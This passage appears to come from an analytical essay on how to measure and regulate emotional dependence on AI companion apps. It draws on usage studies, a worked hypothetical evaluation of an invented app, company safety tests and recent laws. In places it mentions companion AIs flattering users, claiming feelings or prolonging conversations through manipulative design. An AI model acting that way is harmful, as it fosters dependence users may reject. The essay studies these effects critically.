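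The share of people who are severely reliant could be quite different from the share of conversations that show it. If severely reliant users have 50 conversations a week, everyone else has five, and all of the reliant users' conversations show their reliance, then 1 in 2,500 conversations would mean about 1 in 25,000 people. If only a tenth of their conversations showed it, the figure would be about 1 in 2,500 people. Claude is a general assistant, so the rate may be much higher on a companion app.

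Sharma and colleagues studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. Some of these users wrote that the message "wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false and acted on it still gave high ratings.

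This is weaker evidence of approval followed by regret than it may appear, because the study compared different conversations rather than asking the same people twice. It also used expressions of regret to identify some of the cases in which users had acted, so lower ratings in those cases were to be expected. It did not report separate ratings for conversations that showed reliance. But it does give companies a good reason not to treat a thumbs up as endorsement, especially since the users with false beliefs were still pleased.

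### Methods that go beyond asking

Economists have found ways to measure whether people want to use a product less than they do. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on social media and web browsers. They separated two parts of addiction: habit formation, in which using something now makes a person use it more later, and self-control problems, in which a person plans to use it less and then doesn't.

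To measure habit formation, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. *Digital addiction* (2026), their later summary of the experiment, reports that these participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. But a habit can be harmless, so this result alone doesn't show that people rejected their use.

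To measure self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% used them, and app use fell by 16% over 12 weeks. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. Someone who pays for a limit expects to want the app later and is spending money to satisfy a second-order desire not to act on that want.

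The researchers then used a mathematical model to estimate that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. About half of that estimate depends on the model, since the limits alone reduced use by only 16%. The effect also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

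Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones. If a user makes the same mistake about an AI companion, expecting to spend 20 minutes a day with it but spending 45, his approval of the 20 minutes doesn't extend to the other 25.

Paying people to stop altogether, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants, lets them judge a product while they aren't using it. But the amount they ask for is hard to interpret. The widowed teacher might want $500 to give up her companion for two weeks because she values it, and the postgraduate student might want the same because he can't face the first evening without his. Their choices after the two weeks are more informative. Researchers also need to check what people do against usage records. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the others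 did, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

No published study appears to have paid users of AI companions to stop, compared their predicted use with their actual use, or offered to sell them limits, so the estimate of 31% can't be carried over to companions. In one way, companion users' choices would be easier to interpret than social network users'. People may stay on a social network they dislike because their friends are on it, but companion users don't have that reason.

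### When answers mislead

Current users may defend the relationship because other people attack it. In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 28.5% of posts sought validation from the community, and one member had received a message asking if they were insane for wanting to marry a robot. Someone who has just read such a message is unlikely to mention doubts. Users would probably answer more frankly if someone with no stake in the answer asked them privately.

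Former users can err the other way. Quitting takes effort, and the effort is easier to justify if they believe the companion was always bad. A recovery forum can strengthen that belief by congratulating members on each day without the app. One person in the study by Shen and colleagues dreamed of having broken their streak. Old messages and diaries can show whether the conversations left a user miserable at the time. But the user may have understood something since then, so the records should correct their memory of events without overriding their present opinion of them.

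Lonely users may approve of a companion because they have nothing else. In roughly a quarter of the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Asking such a user whether he would prefer human company may not be enough, since someone with an adaptive preference, who has come to want only what is available to him, will sincerely say no. Inviting him to a weekly lunch club is a better test. If he joins and still wants his evening conversations with the companion, his approval didn't depend on having no alternative.

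Outsiders can mistake shame for reflection. A man whose sister has laughed at him may say he wishes he had never installed the app, and she may take this as proof that he has reconsidered. One person quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues had disliked the habit from the start. They felt ashamed, but they also felt empty because they couldn't hug their companion. The emptiness is a reason to reject the relationship itself, while the shame may only reflect what other people think. An interviewer can separate the two by asking whether the user would still want to stop if nobody else ever knew about the companion.

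### A study of one product

Suppose independent researchers want to know whether users of a companion app called Marlow endorse their reliance on it. The company gives them a random sample of 600 adults who have used the app for at least six months and on at least half of the past 30 days. Of these, 400 agree to take part. The researchers also interview 100 people who have closed their accounts, because a sample of current users leaves out anyone who has rejected the app.

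Some people use a companion to keep from harming themselves. The researchers would not ask them to take a break, so the results would not apply to them.

1. Days 1 to 14: Users predict how many minutes a day they will spend on Marlow, and the app records the real figure. Each evening they rate how calm they feel before and after talking to it. They also report any attempts to cut down.

2. Day 15: The researchers show each user how much time and money they have spent. They explain which features the company designed to prolong conversations and how often the companion agrees with people. Users then reread several of their old conversations, picked at random.

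3. Days 16 to 29: Half of the users, chosen at random, give up Marlow and similar apps for two weeks. The rest do so for one day. Both groups get the same bonus, to avoid the uneven dropout in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

4. Day 30: In the morning, away from the app, users choose what access they will have for the next eight weeks. They can have unlimited access, a daily limit that they set themselves, or no access. All three options are free, and any change takes a day to come into force, so nobody can undo the choice in a weak moment. Everyone also gets an invitation to a weekly social group nearby.

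5. Day 58: Users choose again.

Each time a user makes a choice, the researchers ask three questions. How much would you use Marlow next month if you could simply decide and it would happen? Would you choose differently if nobody else would ever know? What have you gained from using Marlow, and what have you lost?

This design applies the four conditions for endorsement. The information on day 15 deals with false beliefs and with how the bond arose, the break provides distance, and the second choice tests stability. The break also weakens the habit, as the payments for using social media less did, so it isn't entirely neutral. That is another reason to ask again on day 58, when users who kept their access have had four weeks to get used to the app again.

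### Working through the results

Here are some invented results from the 400 users.

| Choice on day 30 | Two-week break | One-day break |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited access | 120 | 150 |
| A daily limit | 44 | 34 |
| No access | 16 | 6 |
| Left the study | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Sixty per cent of the long-break group chose unlimited access, compared with 75% of the short-break group. Time away from Marlow seems to have changed some people's minds, although dropout could explain most of the difference. If all 20 people who left the long-break group would have chosen unlimited access, its share would rise to 70%, and the remaining gap could easily be chance.

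The choice on day 30 is not yet a considered judgement. The next table adds the answers from day 58 for the long-break group.

| Result | Users | How the researchers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 105 | Chose unlimited access both times |
| Rejects the amount | 29 | Set a limit and kept it |
| Rejects the relationship | 8 | Chose no access both times and would do so even if nobody knew |
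| Unsettled | 38 | Changed their choice, or chose no access only because of what others might think |
| Unknown | 20 | Left the study |

The 38 unsettled users include six who chose unlimited access, joined the weekly group and then no longer wanted the companion. They had a good reason to change their minds, and their earlier approval may have depended on having nobody to talk to. Three others chose no access both times but would have gone back to Marlow if nobody could find out. Their choice came from stigma rather than reflection, so it shouldn't be counted as rejecting the companion.

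Of the 200 users, 37 (18.5%) reject either the relationship or the amount of time they spend on it. If everyone who was unsettled or left the study also did, the figure would be 47.5%. The company could fairly say that about half of these users approve, but not that the rest do.

People can reject a habit without being dependent on it. Suppose the records from the first two weeks show that 22 of the 37 who reject their habit had tried to cut down and failed, and no longer felt calmer after talking to Marlow. Those 22 people, or 11% of the group, have a dependence they reject. The other 15 wanted to use Marlow less and could probably have done so with a reminder. If 12 of the 105 who approve of their habit show the same pattern, they are dependent too.

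The 11% figure covers only people who agreed to take part. A third of those invited refused, and they may include the users who would have found two weeks without their companion hardest.

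## Reaching a verdict on a particular product

Suppose Marlow, the invented companion app, has 10,000 adult users who have had it for at least six months and open it on at least half of all days. An evaluator wants to know whether Marlow has made more than 3% of them dependent in a way they would reject on reflection. The 3% threshold is a value judgement, and she should choose it before she sees any results, because otherwise the company could argue for a higher one afterwards.

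### Six results for one app

The results below are invented. Most come from the 200 users in the endorsement study who gave up Marlow for two weeks, because only they had judged it after time away from it. "Dependent" means a person has tried and failed to use Marlow less and no longer feels calmer after talking to it.

| Question | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bond an attachment? | 30 of the 200 show all four functions. Of these, 7 are dependent, as are 41 of the other 170. | Suggestive |
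| Does Marlow's design cause dependence? | In a six-month trial with 2,000 new users, 12% became dependent on the standard app and 8% on a plainer version. | Decisive about the design |
| Do users want it more while liking it less? | Over six months, average enjoyment fell from 66 to 60 out of 100, and daily openings rose from 1.5 to 2.1. | Suggestive |
| Does it replace human contact? | In a trial with a waiting list, users ate 0.1 fewer meals a week with others (margin of error: 0.4 fewer to 0.2 more). | Inconclusive |
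| How do users grieve? | After an update, 52% grieved. Two months later, 5% still had trouble working or sleeping. | Suggestive |
| Do users endorse their reliance? | 22 of the 200 have a dependence they reject, and 12 have one they approve of. Another 14 are dependent but were unsettled or left the study. | Decisive |

The endorsement result is decisive because it alone covers both parts of the standard, dependence and rejection. Some people might become dependent on any companion, so the trial with new users compares Marlow with a plainer version that sometimes disagrees, sends no notifications and doesn't protest when people leave. The comparison shows how much of the dependence comes from the company's choices.

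The other results help to explain what is happening but could not settle the question. Dependence is about as common among attached users (23%) as among the rest (24%), so for this app, attachment is almost no help in predicting whether someone is dependent. Enjoyment fell and openings rose on average, but the users who enjoyed the app less may not be the ones who opened it more.

### The verdict and its uncertainty

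The best estimate is that 11% of long-term users (22 of 200), or about 1,100 people, have a dependence they would reject. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 16%. If all 14 of the dependent users who were unsettled or left would also reject their dependence, the figure would be 18%.

A third of the people invited to the study refused, which makes the overall rate more uncertain. If the true rate among those willing to take part is 7% and nobody who refused has the problem, the overall rate is about 5%. If the true rate is 18% and those who refused are twice as likely to have the problem, the overall rate is 24%. Even the low figure is above 3%, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that Marlow fails.

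She can be less sure how much the design contributes. The two versions differed by 4 percentage points, but the margin of error allows for anything from 1.4 to 6.6. If the true difference is 4 points, the design accounts for a third of the dependence (4 ÷ 12). If that also holds for the 1,100, the plainer version would have spared about 370 of them. She has no good evidence either way on human contact. Her verdict also doesn't cover people who use Marlow to keep from harming themselves, because the study excluded them.

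Suppose that 20 of the 22 had chosen unlimited access both times, after the same break and with the same information, and that every other result stayed the same. Just as many users would be dependent, and the design would be just as much to blame, but only 2 of the 200 (1%) would have a dependence they reject. The evaluator still could not clear Marlow, because the 14 uncertain cases could bring the figure to 8%. Her verdict would change from "fails" to "not shown", and she would next find those 14 people and ask them again.

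Changing the grief result would have no such effect. Even if 90% of users had grieved after the update instead of 52%, Marlow would still fail in the original case, and the verdict in the altered case would still be "not shown".

### Why screening individuals is harder

A company would find it difficult to identify its dependent users and help them one by one, even if it preferred to, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of each week's users and 0.03% of messages show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer put the number of users showing these signs at 1.2 million. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure.

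Suppose a company screens 100,000 users with a detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are real cases, the detector catches 135 of the 150. It also flags about 4,990 of the other 99,850 users, so fewer than 3% of the people it flags are real cases (135 of about 5,130). For even half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 of the users who aren't real cases.

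The same detector's flags would be right much more often on Marlow, where the problem is more common. It would catch 990 of the 1,100 real cases, and 69% of its flags would be right, but the company would still be giving false warnings to 445 of the other 8,900 users.

For a verdict on the whole product, the evaluator needs to know only the detector's error rates, not which flags are wrong. The detector would flag 14.35% of Marlow's users. To estimate the true share, she can subtract the 5% false-alarm rate, then divide by the difference between the share of true cases the detector catches (90%) and the false-alarm rate: (14.35 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 11%. No such correction exists for a single user's result. When cases are rare, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 4.9% on ChatGPT instead of 5%, the estimate would rise from 0.15%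 to 0.27%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a rare disease. If 0.15% is simply the share of users its system flagged, at most 0.15% of users were wrongly flagged, but most of those flags could still be wrong. Even a correct flag would show only heightened attachment, which is not the same as dependence, let alone dependence that the user rejects.

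A company's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much harm the response would do if the flag were wrong. Showing a flagged user how long he spent on the app last month would do little harm, but locking his account could do a lot.

### What companies measure now

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* adds emotional reliance to the company's standard safety testing before release. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains the test, in which an AI grader checks whether a model's replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. If a user says he prefers talking to AI, for example, OpenAI wants the model to be friendly but encourage him to spend time with people as well. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the October 2025 update of GPT-5 followed the policy 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version.

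Clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore measures compliance with one company's answers to questions on which experts disagree.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. The card reports a separate test of emotional reliance for under-18s, on which GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the scores do not show how often bad replies occur in ordinary use, because these tests use hard cases.

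Outside researchers have a similar test, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025). They started with 698 posts containing the word "companion" from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, and picked out 53 detailed personal accounts. From these they listed behaviours such as naming the AI, confiding in it about grief or preferring it to people. Three AI models then wrote messages showing each behaviour. The finished benchmark has 368 messages covering 31 behaviours.

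An evaluator sends each message to a model and classifies the reply. A reply reinforces companionship if the model flatters the user, claims human feelings, tries to prolong the conversation or presents AI as better than people. It maintains boundaries if the model points the user to other people or resists being treated as human. Other replies are neutral. When told that it alone understood the user, Claude gently encouraged the user to look after their human relationships, while Google's Gemma-3 replied that this meant "so much" to it. Reinforcing replies were more common than boundary-maintaining ones in all four models tested, though newer models have since replaced those four.

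A model that sets more boundaries is not always better, and Kaffee and colleagues stress that emotional support matters too. They count a follow-up question as a way of retaining users if it goes beyond the information the person needs, so a model could lose marks for asking the widowed teacher how the call to her sister went.

These tests measure how the model behaves, not whether users, on reflection, want to depend on it. A model could answer every test message well while a user like the postgraduate student went on consulting it before every text to a friend. Another could score badly even though most of its users know what it is like and want to keep it. The tests are useful because they are cheap and companies can run them before anyone is harmed. They could have helped Marlow's maker design the plainer version, but only a trial with users could show that this version reduced dependence.

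### What the laws require

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | A protocol on suicide and self-harm, disclosure where users might think the chatbot is human, and reminders every three hours for known minors to take a break |
| New York's companion law of 2025 | In force since November 2025 | A protocol on suicide and self-harm, and reminders to all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
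| New York's law on minors of 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No flattery, simulated relationships or ten other listed features for under-18s |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | No inducing of emotional dependence, a warning to users who show signs of it, and an easy way to leave |

None of these laws defines dependence, and only China's uses the word. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, covers systems that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship. It would treat the teacher and the student the same way. An injured user can sue only over a breach of the listed duties, not simply for becoming dependent.

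California has since gone further for children. In September 2026 it required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The new laws also limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Such limits reduce heavy use, which is easier to measure than dependence but not the same.

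Shi and colleagues object that SB 243 deals with single interactions, whereas people change whom they confide in gradually, over weeks. They want chatbots to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, which would help users judge their reliance. They also want independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with loneliness and less human contact. But unless the auditors can compare similar people, they could mistake loneliness that led people to use chatbots heavily for harm the chatbots caused.

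The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) corrects one false belief that would undermine a user's approval, namely that he is talking to a person. Most users already know they are not. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. This exemption may cover general chatbots, which most British adults who use AI for companionship rely on.

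New York's newer law, the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), closes that gap for under-18s by covering almost any AI system that holds a continuing conversation. Its text does not list "building emotional dependency" among the banned features, although Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it does. The law instead bans features that might lead to dependence, whatever the young user thinks of them, which is easier to defend for a thirteen-year-old than for an adult.

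China's measures come closest to the standard of dependence that users would reject. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures forbid companies from catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there, which would rule out manipulative farewells. Companies must also give notice before closing a service, where they can.

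But the measures don't explain how to recognise "excessive dependence", as the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) confirms. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* reported that an earlier draft would have made companies monitor users' levels of addiction. The final version requires companies that find signs of dependence to show the user a pop-up reminder that AI wrote the replies. A false alarm would do little harm, but the postgraduate student already knows that AI writes the replies.

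Large services must also file safety assessments. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that these cover the number of users and the time they spend on the service but do not score emotional dependence separately. The measures also do not cover whether users approve of their reliance, so a cautious company might treat the teacher as a problem.

### How restrictions could harm isolated users

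Companies may respond to vague rules by removing more than the rules require. On the day China's measures took effect, Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, shut down user-built personas with ten days' notice. Just Security reports that some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The grief doesn't prove that the closures were a mistake, but they applied to everyone, including people who would have chosen to keep their companion after careful thought. Smaller apps kept running, so dependent users may have moved to those.

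Closing Marlow would have similar drawbacks. It would end an unwanted dependence for about 1,100 people, if they did not switch to another app, but it would also take a companion away from about 5,250 who approve of their reliance (105 of the 200 in the study). Those with few friends would probably lose most. A therapist quoted in a TechRadar headline makes the case for them: "Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful."

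A supporter of restriction could reply that an isolated user approves of the companion only because he has no alternative. That may be true, but taking the companion away doesn't give him an alternative.

Even narrow rules can have harmful side effects. New York's law on minors bars chatbots from using what a young person said about their health or wellbeing more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to pose as an old friend. Read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from considering that a teenager had talked about suicide the day before. GPT-6 Astra has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and the law could prevent OpenAI from using it with minors, who may need it most.

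For adults, a regulator could require Marlow to make the plainer version the default, offer daily limits and let users switch back to the original after a day's delay. The teacher could keep her evening conversations, and the student would have a better chance of cutting down. The regulator would still need to check that the plainer version comforts lonely people as well as the original does, which the trial of the two versions did not measure.
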